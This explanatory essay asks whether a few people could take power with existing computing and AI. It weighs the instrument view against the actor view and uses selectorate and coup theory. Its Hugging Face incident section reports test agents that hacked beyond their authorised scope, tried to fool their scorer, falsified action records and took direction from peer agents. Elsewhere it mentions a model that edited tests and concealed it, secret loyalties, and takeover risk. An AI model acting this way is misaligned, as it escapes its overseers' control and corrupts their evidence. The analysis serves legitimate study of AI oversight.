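# Could a small group take control with today's computing? AI as an instrument of the people who command it

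## The claim, where it comes from, and the terms it needs

Governments, armed forces, banks and media companies do much of their work through computers, and far fewer people control those computers than depend on them. Since the 1940s, some writers on technology have worried that the people in control could use this position to take power. Artificial intelligence (AI) has added to the worry because software can now do much of the work that once required many clerks, analysts or censors.

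In its strict form, the claim is that existing computers, networks, data and AI software are enough for a few people to gain political, military and economic control. It does not depend on a robot army or on autonomous AI, meaning AI that pursues long tasks, or uses force, without a person deciding each step. Soldiers, police officers, judges, tax inspectors and the engineers who keep the data centres running would still be human. Anyone who defends the strict claim has to explain why all those people would go along, or why it would not matter if they refused.

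Few writers defend the claim explicitly. Resilience's opinion piece *Are computers and democracy compatible?* (2025) comes closest. It describes a small group of technologists taking over the US federal government's computer network, and argues that their control of the network and its records exposed the whole population to manipulation, fraud and blackmail. The argument rests on access to ordinary computers and the information in them. But the piece also says that the group had the president's blessing. Because someone who already held lawful office let the group in, the episode cannot show by itself that computing was enough.

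### Two stronger claims

Most people who write about AI and the concentration of power have in mind AI more capable than today's, and it is easy to mistake their evidence for evidence about the strict claim that a small group could take control with today's computing.

Some writers expect AI to take control for itself. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a hostile AI would not have to build its own industry first. It could use the computers people have already built, take over their industrial machines, and have existing robots make whatever came next. This argument relies on existing infrastructure, as the strict claim does, but no human gives the orders. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, describes a military version. If every army comes to depend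 on AI, and the American and Chinese systems are both misaligned (they pursue goals their operators did not intend), the two systems might cooperate to disempower both governments, even without sharing a goal. Cotra adds that the situation would be precarious even without misalignment, particularly if AI began to speed up AI research.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has described future AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) asks who rules that country, the AI or the company that owns the building. The strict claim assumes that the company does, or whoever commands the company. This is the instrument view, which treats an AI system as added capacity for the people who command it. The actor view treats the system as a separate party whose behaviour can depart from anyone's orders.

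In the other stronger claim, people stay in charge but need far better machines. Dean Ball, in *These Parchment Barriers*, written for the Strategic Futures team at the AI company OpenAI, argues that political power has always rested on labour. Rulers needed soldiers, police and a bureaucracy, and taxpayers to fund all three. Ball thinks that autonomous systems may soon let a state use force without cooperative soldiers, that the output of data centres may provide its revenue, and that much of the bureaucracy could run itself. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* makes a sharper version of the same argument, saying that even dictators rely on others today and that advanced AI could replace those others with systems loyal to one person. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, add that the people replaced would include the generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials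 who might otherwise stage a coup.

These authors supply the main objection to the strict claim. They fear that AI will end rulers' need for the cooperation of many people. If rulers still need that cooperation, today's computing is probably not enough on its own for a small group to take control.

Estimates for one claim transfer poorly to the other for the same reason. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent. The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and that its controllers can make it reliably do what they intend. The strict claim assumes neither. The figure also draws on gut estimates, as nonplus acknowledges. Whether AI could replace officials at all is also disputed. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment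 Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, deny that even AI of general human ability promises a truly post-human bureaucracy. If they are right, the stronger claim loses some of its support, but the strict claim is unaffected because it never relied on replacing officials.

Another related claim is that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without anyone seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen simply because machines become the more competitive choice in one role after another. Evidence of this gradual loss, such as a falling share of human labour in some industry, bears on the strict claim only if it also shows a few identifiable people gaining the power that others lose.

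### Dubarle's governing machine and Wiener's answer

The strict claim is older than the phrase "artificial intelligence". In October 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, theologian and logician, reviewed it in the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* on 28 December, under a headline about a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing. Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French campaign group, reprinted the article in *Règne machinal* (2021). Dubarle was speculating about future machines. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, points out that almost no real computers existed anywhere when he wrote, and none in France.

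He began from machines that engineers had built or could soon build. One kind predicted the path of an aircraft for anti-aircraft guns; others might sort documents, run a postal-cheque office or play chess. He wrote that they all gathered information and worked on it until they reached a result, which could be a decision. He asked why such a machine could not be given figures on production and markets, along with the average psychology of the population, and compute the most probable course of events. Human affairs allow only probabilities, but the anti-aircraft predictor already worked with those. Governing, in his account, also resembles a game in the sense of the mathematician John von Neumann, a situation in which each player's best move depends on what the others do. A state with the machine would be the best-informed player in every such game at once. It could offer anyone else a choice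 between near-immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, without any violence from outside the game.

Dubarle then listed his doubts. The volume of information was enormous. Worse, people react to what happens to them, so the rules of the game change during play. His example was the Gallup poll's failure in the American election that autumn. He could see only two ways to make prediction stable. Either the mass of players stays unaware enough for informed players to exploit it, or people have enough goodwill to hand their decisions to one or a few privileged players. Both conditions concern the population, and a faster computer does not satisfy either. Triclot reports that by September 1950 Dubarle was playing the idea down, saying that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

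Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, took up the review and moved the danger. The governing machine did not frighten him as something that might rule by itself, since it was far too crude. What he feared, in the wording of the revised edition of 1954, was that one person or a bloc of people might use such machines to "increase their control over the rest of the human race". (Steve Heims, who introduced a later reprint, says that the 1954 edition differs significantly from the first.)

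That is close to the strict claim, but Wiener wrote of a group *increasing* its control, which implies that it already has some. He did not say that a few people could start with no power and gain it through computing. He also thought that machines could not take in the great range of possibilities in human life, so they could dominate only a society in which individuals had become almost alike.

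Wiener also thought political leaders might control a population without hardware, through techniques just as narrow and mechanical. He counted bureaus, armies and corporations as machines of flesh and blood, and he thought the groups of policymakers applying game theory to one another on both sides of the Cold War were already a kind of governing machine. He did not expect machines to stay helpless either, and later in the same chapter he warned that a machine able to learn could make decisions its owners would not have made.

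The view of governing machines as instruments persisted. In 1980 Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of France's school for senior officials, revisited the subject in *Le Monde*. By his figures, the average French person then appeared in two hundred files. He concluded that such machines make their holders more effective but no wiser. Pièces et main d'œuvre reprint his conclusion alongside Dubarle's.

### Compute, the stack and the people who command it

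Dubarle pictured one machine with one owner, but the present equivalent has many parts, and different people can stop or direct each of them. *Compute* means processing capacity, especially the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI models. The *computing stack* is the set of layers that together deliver computing to users.

| Layer | What it consists of | What happens if its holder refuses service |
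|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | Machines that form circuits on silicon | Factories cannot expand or replace worn machines; existing chips keep working |
| Chips | Processors, including those specialised for AI | The customer gains no new capacity but keeps what it has |
| Data centres and power | Buildings full of chips, with cooling and electricity | Everything running inside stops |
| Cloud services | Data-centre capacity for rent over a network | One customer loses its systems while others carry on |
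| Networks | Cables, mobile masts, satellites, routing equipment | Offices and people lose contact, even if their own machines work |
| Data | Records of people, payments, movements and messages | An office no longer knows whom to pay, tax or look for |
| Models | Trained AI systems, stored as very large sets of numbers | Users lose the model, unless it is open-weight and they run their own copy |
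| Applications | The programs people use, from payroll to search | A particular job stops, or staff do it by hand |

(An open-weight model is one whose developer has published those numbers, so that others can run it on their own machines.)

The layers differ a good deal in how quickly cutting off access does harm. Closing a cloud account can hurt its user within minutes, whereas a ban on chip-making equipment may take years to have an effect. The layers also differ in concentration. Stead and Hobbs, for instance, attribute more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute to just three companies. We can infer little about the other layers from a large share of one.

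The *controlling group* is the few people whose orders a computing stack, or a decisive part of it, carries out. An official with a legal order, or an administrator with the right password, can direct a data centre immediately, even if the shareholders who own it cannot. The assessor, the person who has to judge the claim, therefore identifies whose instructions take effect and then who could override them.

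### What counts as control

Stead and Hobbs, borrowing from the sociologist Max Weber, define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, including when others resist. Resistance is the most important part of the definition. A company whose products everybody likes may be very rich, but its ability to get its way against people who object has not been tested.

*Political control* means that the group decides who holds office and what the state's administration does, and that opponents cannot remove it through elections, courts or parliament. *Military control* means that the armed forces and police obey the group and will not act against it. *Economic control* means that the group decides who may produce, trade and receive payment, and on what terms. Stead and Hobbs add control over facts and knowledge, which in the strict claim is mainly a means to political control. They also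 reserve the word "extreme" for cases where a small group severely disempowers a majority in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. The strict claim requires less than this, and a group might hold a country for eight months and then lose it, so an assessor has to say how long control must last before it counts.

Much of what people offer as evidence of control shows only influence or a power to block. A group has *influence* when it changes what others choose but they can still choose otherwise. For example, a company that ranks news stories puts a candidate's scandal at the top of every screen, and voters read it and elect the candidate anyway. A group has *a power to block* when it can stop others from acting. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* describes the ordinary case, in which the operator of a closed AI service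 restricts its customers or withdraws access. An operator that cuts off a ministry can halt the ministry's work, but it has not made any official act on its behalf. A group has *a power to command* when it can make others act even if they would rather not, as when a colonel orders a battalion to occupy the television station and the battalion goes.

A group that can block something others need can sometimes use the threat of blocking it to command them. Dubarle's choice between ruin and cooperation is a threat of this kind. It succeeds only if the victim has no substitute for what the group would cut off and cannot hit back. A government usually can hit back, since it can send police to the data centre. nonplus puts the routes led by AI company executives at only about 8 per cent, even in a world with superintelligence, mainly because the company has to get past its own government.

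Command over machines is also different from command over people, though the two are easy to confuse. An administrator with access to a payroll system can stop a sergeant's salary, but the sergeant still decides whether to obey the administrator, ignore him or arrest him. That decision depends partly on what other sergeants are doing.

To judge the strict claim, the assessor first decides whether the AI systems in question are instruments of the people who control them, then counts the people whose cooperation the group would still need. Next, the assessor establishes who holds the compute and measures how far surveillance weakens opposition. The assessor then tests the political, military and economic routes to control separately, checks which safeguards in law, contracts, staff and the models themselves would hold, and combines the results into an estimate.

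## Deciding whether an AI system counts as its controllers' instrument

The strict claim relies on the view that AI is an instrument of the people who command it. On that view, an assessor can estimate a group's strength from its aims and the computing it holds. If the view is wrong, some of that computing may go into work that nobody ordered or may serve someone else, in which case the estimate will be too high.

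Economists study a similar difficulty as the *principal-agent problem*. A principal hires an agent to act on their behalf but cannot fully observe what the agent does or knows. For example, a shop owner who is away all week cannot tell whether sales were low because it rained or because the assistant closed early. The owner can visit unannounced or pay a commission on sales, but a commission may lead the assistant to push goods that customers later return.

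People who command an AI system can also see its results more easily than how it reached them, and reading the program does not help much. Nate Soares told Yascha Mounk, in an interview for Persuasion, that developers grow these systems, and that an AI is more like a strange organism than a traditional computer program. He described user reports of a system that changed the tests its code had to pass instead of fixing the code, acknowledged the mistake, then did the same thing again and hid what it had done.

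### The four-part test

An assessor can ask four questions about any AI system on which a group would depend:

1. Does the system do what its controllers intend?
2. Can they tell when it does not?
3. Does it obey them alone?
4. Would it stop if they told it to?

The answer to each question is yes, no or untested, and it applies only to a specific task under specific conditions. A system that sorts tax records well under supervision may behave differently when it runs unsupervised for a week with network access.

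*Intention* is hard to pin down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes the criterion developers used in training, the instruction a system receives in use, and the objective that best describes what it then does. Suppose a ministry wants to catch large tax evaders and tells a system to flag suspicious returns. The developer trained the system by rewarding flags that inspectors upheld. The system flags small shopkeepers, who rarely appeal, so the ministry doesn't get what it wanted even though nobody gave a bad order.

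A system that makes ordinary mistakes can still count as its controllers' instrument. If it misreads every fiftieth record, the assessor rates it as less useful. Departures from its instructions that all go in the same direction matter more, because thousands of copies may make them at once.

*Detection* matters because a group that cannot see a system's failures will keep relying on it. A person can check a list of a hundred names but not ten million actions. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to use AI to review AI. The group would then need satisfactory answers to the same four questions about the reviewing system.

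An AI system's capacity belongs to the group commanding it only if the system obeys nobody else, a condition called *exclusive obedience*. If another party can also direct the system, such as its supplier, an intruder with a stolen password, or another AI system whose messages it treats as instructions, the group cannot count on it in a conflict with that party.

*Stopping* limits the damage from the other failures. A system might have a reason to keep running, and Sienicki and Sienicki put the reason as an inequality. Let *V* be the expected value of an outcome under whatever criterion describes the system's choices. The criterion favours carrying on when

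*V*(continue) > *V*(stop),

after counting the costs of both. Often this is false, because the task is finished, another system can take over, or the criterion itself gives weight to authorised interruption. Even if it is true, resistance does not follow. The trained system would have to act on the incentive, and it would need some available action that could affect the interruption. A translation program that can only return text has no such action. The assessor therefore has to know what a system can reach as well as how it has behaved.

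### The argument for treating AI as a tool

An essay in Breakthrough Journal from November 2026 defends the instrument view. Its two authors say they have no special expertise in AI, but they have spent much of their careers examining claims that technology will bring catastrophe. They accept that governments and criminals could do terrible damage with AI, and argue that the software wouldn't need autonomy for that.

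The essay applies the argument to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps.) The essay attributes the break-in to training. The agents had learned tactics that human hackers have used for decades, and training had rewarded cheating that went undetected. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing budgets, and confined them poorly. On this account, the agents did not act of their own volition.

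Someone who holds the actor view can accept nearly all of that, because none of the four questions depends on whether the AI has volition. A shop assistant who falsifies the till records because nobody ever checked has also learned from rewards, but is still a problem for the owner.

The essay also calls the concept of misalignment incoherent, because people use the word both for a model that follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and for one that breaks its instructions by hacking a website to find an answer. This complaint is fair when nobody has said whose wishes count. It is much weaker once the assessor names the controllers, because only the bioweapon model does what its user intends. For the strict claim, that obedient model is the more worrying of the two.

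Sienicki and Sienicki likewise hold that misuse requires no divergence from the user's intention. They express what a person can do with AI help as

*C*(effective) = *f*(*C*(user), *C*(AI), *X*),

where *C*(user) is what the person can do unaided, *C*(AI) is the system's capability and *X* is the outside access available to them. They do not put numbers to the function. Its use is to make the assessor state a baseline and notice access. The same search software gives a minister who can open every state file far more than it gives a clerk who can open none. They add that surveillance, prediction, persuasion and automated decision support can shift power between people without the AI acting independently. But they do not treat concentration as proof of lasting control, which would also require an explanation of why the available means of correction would fail.

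### The argument for treating AI as an actor

Christiano, who helped invent a training method behind modern chatbots and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argued for the actor view in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He was speaking for himself. In the text he published with Wiblin, he says people ended up in conflict with programs they wrote to do what they wanted because training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. A system like that would fail on intention, and its controllers' attempts to correct it could make its cheating harder to detect.

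Christiano's account of training is more directly relevant to the strict claim than his forecast. He sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, by which he means that AI systems would pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and no person could stop them. He says any figure is a subjective opinion, and his own have changed quickly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), citing Gizmodo, gives his September estimates of the risk of a catastrophic loss of control as 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. In a November podcast that Zvi Mowshowitz summarised in his newsletter thezvi, Christiano said the one-year risk was closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent.

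Those forecasts depend heavily on systems much more capable than today's, so they are weak evidence about how well today's systems obey. Mowshowitz also lists ways a serious incident could stop short of takeover. For example, a system might obtain its reward and seek no further control, or people might notice in time.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, reach the actor view by a different route. They count some AI systems as a fourth societal actor beside people, the state and enterprises, without making any claim about machine consciousness. They call something an actor when others must orient their behaviour around it, must treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. Their precedent is the corporation, which courts and officials came to treat as an actor because they already had to negotiate with companies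 and regulate them, not because they believed companies were conscious. One of their AI examples is a bank that freezes a customer's account in response to its fraud-detection system.

The criterion doesn't specify who must be unable to override the system. The bank's customer cannot override it, but the bank's head of payments may be able to switch it off quickly. The system is therefore the bank's instrument, even though it is like an institution to the customer. A controlling group could own many systems that meet this criterion and still have all of them follow its orders.

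Two qualities on the paper's list do affect the controllers themselves. Opacity makes it harder for them to spot when the system departs from what they want. What the paper calls infrastructural embeddedness means that an organisation has arranged its work around a system and would suffer if it removed it. For example, a benefits office can order its software to stop, but if everyone who knew the old procedure has left, it may be unable to work without the software.

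### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident is a good worked example because OpenAI and an outside team published separate accounts on the same day, 26 August. Two staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research wrote the outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI's premises. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

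In an OpenAI evaluation called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work in isolation. Many had tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from this unsolved set.

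According to METR, about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use.

The agents did not do what OpenAI intended. The instructions restricted each agent to the specified flaw. METR analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and found that the agents had identified the attack as out of scope but joined it anyway. This contradicts an early report by Fortune (2026), which suggested that the AI had not known it was hacking and was just completing a task.

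Most of the agents were looking for information about the automated scorer so they could fool it. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their results. The company concluded that the agents had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed". It also found that complex cheating had become more frequent during an earlier training run, and that training had then reinforced it.

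The extent to which the agents had an aim of their own is debatable. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), a personal view, METR investigator Cotra stresses that agents often helped their peers to their own detriment, even running experiments likely to ruin their own tasks. A reader commenting on her post offers a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found hiding information useful. That explanation fits the attempts to fool the scorer better than it fits the sacrifices. METR also mentions OpenAI's training of agents to collaborate in certain settings as a possible cause, but did not investigate it. Under any of these explanations, the agents did things OpenAI had not asked for.

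OpenAI could not tell in time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. One of its teams saw forbidden messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant those signs were. A security alert on 19 July led the company to the agents, six days after the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible only when it asked for some credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been.

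OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. If so, the failure was leaving such monitoring off during these evaluations. But the company was judging its monitors against an event it already understood. The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. METR found false records of actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, all of them apparently small trials.

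METR had too much material to read by hand, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to review it. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol summarised a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive.

The agents did not obey OpenAI alone, because many of them took work from other agents. One coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments during its active periods. OpenAI describes another agent that paused because its task did not cover a real company's systems, then continued after a different agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI had therefore lost exclusive command of the agents, but no rival person was giving them orders.

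*Would the agents stop?* OpenAI ended the runs and locked away the research model's trained parameters, which shows that the company still held the machines. But this is little evidence of whether the agents would have obeyed an instruction to stop, and by then they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Christiano says that the incident unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, but that the agents lacked the ambition for one and did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome. Cotra compares it with the cheating of six months earlier and says it feels more than halfway to a full takeover. This is a judgement about severity, not an estimate of how likely a takeover is.

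The test's conditions matter more to the strict claim than the distance to a takeover. OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards it applies to its products. It later measured how readily a model compromised infrastructure in ExploitGym and found that ChatGPT's normal setup could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. This supports Breakthrough Journal's point that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released models under reasonable safeguards.

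A group seizing power would have those safeguards if it used an ordinary commercial service for routine paperwork, but it might remove them if they blocked illegal orders. Removing them might also make the system somewhat less obedient. OpenAI's measurement does not settle whether it would, so an assessor should enter "untested" for systems altered in this way.

After any later incident, an assessor can use some of the questions that METR wants outside investigators to answer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists them, including which safeguards were active, whether copies of a model colluded, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agent would have done worse in other circumstances. METR's inquiry into the July incident did not cover the causes in training or the agent's willingness to do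 worse.

### Secret loyalty

Nobody had intended the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face case. A system can also depart from its apparent controllers' wishes because somebody else arranged it. A *secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve someone other than its apparent controllers.

Forethought distinguishes secret loyalty from singular loyalty, its term for an AI workforce that obeys one leader alone. Singular loyalty can be open, so other people may have a chance to object before the system enters service. Forethought compares a secretly loyal system to a human spy. Such a system appears to serve the law and the public while it advances a small group's interests.

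Suppose an interior ministry buys software to decide which reports of unrest reach the minister, and it works well for two years. The supplier's founder has arranged for it to play down reports about one faction, but only in the week of an election. The ministry's tests find nothing wrong because they never recreate that week. The system fails on exclusive obedience and is the founder's instrument, even though it appears to the minister to pass all four questions.

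The instrument view still holds in such a case, but the assessor has misidentified the controlling group. To identify it correctly, the assessor has to find out who trained the system, who can still alter it, and whether anyone independent has examined it. The situation is different when a developer openly trains a model to refuse certain requests, because the user then knows that the developer's wishes come before their own.

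Forethought thinks that officials and foreign adversaries could introduce secret loyalties, but it sees the leaders of AI projects as the greatest risk, especially if they have already replaced their employees with AI loyal to them. A chief executive could then have that workforce build a secret loyalty into the next generation of systems without any human knowing. Those systems could pass it on to their successors, so a few compromised systems could give rise to an entire AI workforce with the same loyalty. This scenario assumes AI that surpasses top human experts. With today's systems, a leader who wanted a hidden loyalty would probably need help from engineers, any of whom might reveal it.

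### Two errors in counting

An assessor can easily count the same AI system twice, as a group's instrument and as its rival. For example, they might credit a company's chief executive with the work of 100,000 obedient agents, then add the danger that the same agents will take over for themselves. But in any one scenario, the agents' work goes either to the chief executive or elsewhere.

Some invented figures show the effect. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the agents obey throughout an attempt to seize power. The attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success if they obey and a 2 per cent chance if they do not. The chief executive's overall chance is then

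0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.092,

or 9.2 per cent. An assessor who takes the full 10 per cent and adds 5 per cent for a takeover by the agents gets 15 per cent, which is not an estimate of the strict claim at all. If the agents take over for themselves, the chief executive has lost.

The other error is to assume obedience because nobody has yet seen disobedience. A payments system may have processed a million invoices correctly without ever receiving an order to freeze the accounts of opposition members of parliament. It might carry out the order, refuse it, or freeze the wrong accounts. The group would struggle to find out beforehand, because a realistic test means giving the order, which may leave a record. Disobedience shouldn't be assumed without evidence either. The Hugging Face agents' behaviour does not show that payroll software would disobey. Where evidence is missing, the assessor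 can run the estimate twice, once assuming the system obeys and once assuming it doesn't, to see how much the answer changes.

### When the instrument view is a sound approximation

The instrument view works well when a task is short and bounded and somebody can check the result before it takes effect. The system should also have its normal safeguards, take instructions only from people whose identity it can verify, and run on machines its controllers can switch off. Searching files, matching faces, ranking posts and withholding payments can meet these conditions. The view is much less reliable for large numbers of agents that work for days, exchange messages freely and are given tasks that may be impossible.

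Since the strict claim excludes autonomous AI, most of the computing it relies on is more manageable, and the instrument view is a reasonable starting assumption. But that view holds only if people check the results, guard the passwords, read the logs and are ready to switch off the machines. A very small group cannot do much of this itself, and anyone it brings in to help could refuse.

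## Counting the people whose cooperation is still needed

Rulers depend on other people to carry out their orders. A president who wants to close a newspaper needs a lawyer to draft the decree, police officers to lock the building, and a judge who will let the closure stand. They can cooperate reluctantly, but if enough of them refuse, the newspaper keeps publishing. The strict claim therefore depends on how many such people a controlling group would need once software does part of their work, and on how likely those people are to cooperate.

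Some of these people keep the ruler in office, and many more do the work of government. A general who changes sides may bring a government down. One payroll clerk who resigns will not, but 2,000 who resign together might. An assessor has to count both groups, although political scientists have mostly studied the people who keep the ruler in office.

### Selectorate theory

In *The Logic of Political Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues ask why leaders who preside over corruption and war often outlast leaders who bring peace and prosperity. Their answer, selectorate theory, depends on the relative size of two groups. The *selectorate* is everyone who has a chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler must keep to stay in power. Its members receive benefits that other people do not, such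 as business favours or freedom to take bribes. If they defect to a rival and the ruler cannot quickly replace them, the ruler loses power.

The sizes of the two groups vary a good deal. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) lists the selectorate at the death of Richard I of England in 1199 as 197 barons and the pope. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had universal suffrage and so a very large selectorate, but he needed only the Republican Guard and his own clan.

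A small coalition takes less to keep loyal, partly because there are fewer people to reward. Its members also take a greater risk if they defect. A challenger can promise them a great deal, but once in office he will choose the supporters he prefers. In the formal model in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008), a member of a selectorate of size *S* has a *W*/*S* chance of a lasting place in the new coalition of size *W*. The current ruler only has to match the value of that uncertain offer.

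A simplified version shows the size of the effect. Suppose the ruler provides no public services, supporters value rewards in proportion to their size, and they give next year's reward a weight *d* relative to this year's. The share of revenue that the ruler must pay out is then

(1 − *d*) / (1 − *d* × *W*/*S*).

In an invented country with a selectorate of one million, revenue of $100 million a year and *d* = 0.9, a ruler who needs 500,000 supporters must spend about 18 per cent of revenue on them, or $36 each. A ruler who needs only 1,000 must spend about 10 per cent, or roughly $10,000 each. The smaller coalition costs less in total, even though each member receives far more and has much more to lose by leaving.

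Software can reduce the number of supporters a group needs without making them cheaper. Suppose the group still depends on twelve engineers, and only fifteen people in the country could do their job. An engineer who defected could be fairly confident of work under the next ruler, so by the same formula the group would have to pay its engineers 36 per cent of revenue. Soviet leaders, by contrast, had plenty of substitutes for a disloyal official, because almost any citizen could rise to prominence. The assessor should therefore ask how many people could replace each supporter.

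The theory is more useful for raising that question than for producing numbers. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) argue that the statistical method in the book that set out the theory biased its results by omitting relevant variables. Coalition size is also hard to observe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that local patrons in India often deliver votes in blocs, so leaders may need far fewer people than the election results suggest. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) have since built another measure, in *A new indicator of coalition size*. Also, not everyone in a coalition depends on the ruler. A general whose troops are loyal to him personally may do well under the next government too.

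### Coups as coordination

During a coup, officers have little time to compare offers. Drawing on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants, Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* that officers back whichever side they expect to win, because they want to avoid a civil war and do not want to be on the losing side. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). He rejects the idea that it is a battle, which the stronger side wins, or a kind of election, which the more popular side wins.

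A small calculation, with invented values, shows why an officer might join a coup he dislikes. Let *p* be the chance he gives the coup of succeeding, *c* the cost to him of ending up on the losing side, and *a* the value he places on standing by the government. Joining costs him *c*(1 − *p*) on average. Standing by the government is worth *a* − *cp*. He joins if

*p* > 1/2 + *a*/(2*c*).

With *a* = 2 and *c* = 10, he joins once he thinks the coup has more than a 60 per cent chance of succeeding. If everyone reasons this way, an army that solidly backs the government can switch to solidly backing its opponents within a day, without anyone changing their political opinions.

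The expectation that troops would disobey helped defeat the Soviet coup of August 1991. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, relates Singh's account. The plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but the supporters convinced the army and the public that soldiers were deserting the coup in great numbers. The plotters called off the attack on the parliament because they were almost certain that their troops would disobey. An assessor who counted only actual refusals would miss the effect of expected ones.

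Expectations also explain how very small forces have sometimes taken power. Forethought cites coups by 60 soldiers in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and by 10 in Ghana in 1981. In Daniel Filan's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, says that a tenth of an army can be enough if the rest does nothing. But the other nine-tenths still count, because any of them could intervene.

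Governing takes many more people than seizing power does. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. An assessor should therefore count the people needed for the seizure separately from those needed in the months that follow.

Singh's theory has weaknesses that affect the count. Orbach notes that seven of the eight coups Singh studied closely took place in Ghana. He also disputes Singh's conclusion that ideology does not matter. In Germany in July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler was alive. In Japan in February 1936, some senior officers were leaning towards the rebels until the emperor, whom they regarded as divine, ordered the army to put the rebellion down. In the formula above, such loyalty makes *a* very large, and once *a* reaches *c*, the officer will not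 join however likely the coup is to succeed.

Singh found that coups by senior officers succeed more often, which he attributes to their greater ability to shape what others expect. Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, suggests more simply that senior officers may just command more force. If Sutton is right, the group needs the commanders of enough troops, whereas a few people whom others watch closely may be enough if Singh is right.

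### The argument that AI removes the need for consent

The April 2025 Forethought report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar starts from the dependence that selectorate theory describes. Armies, ministries and companies need many people, so power is spread among those people, who can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell a journalist about it. One of the report's examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy refused to dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. Both left office, and the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor.

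If a ruler could replace such people with loyal AI, as the authors fear, he would no longer need to persuade anyone. Strikes would lose their force because machines could do the strikers' work. The ruler could eventually replace even the allies who had helped him into power. In selectorate terms, *W* would fall towards zero. He would also no longer have to find justifications his supporters could accept, a requirement that Davidson told Filan now limits what leaders can openly do.

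Like the argument about secret loyalty, this argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts and is far more advanced than the systems of April 2025. Several parts of it therefore don't support the strict claim, but others apply to existing software.

| Part of the argument | What it requires | Does it hold for today's software? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace soldiers | Robots and drones that can do everything a soldier does | No |
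| Strikes and civil disobedience fail | AI and robots able to take over most jobs | No |
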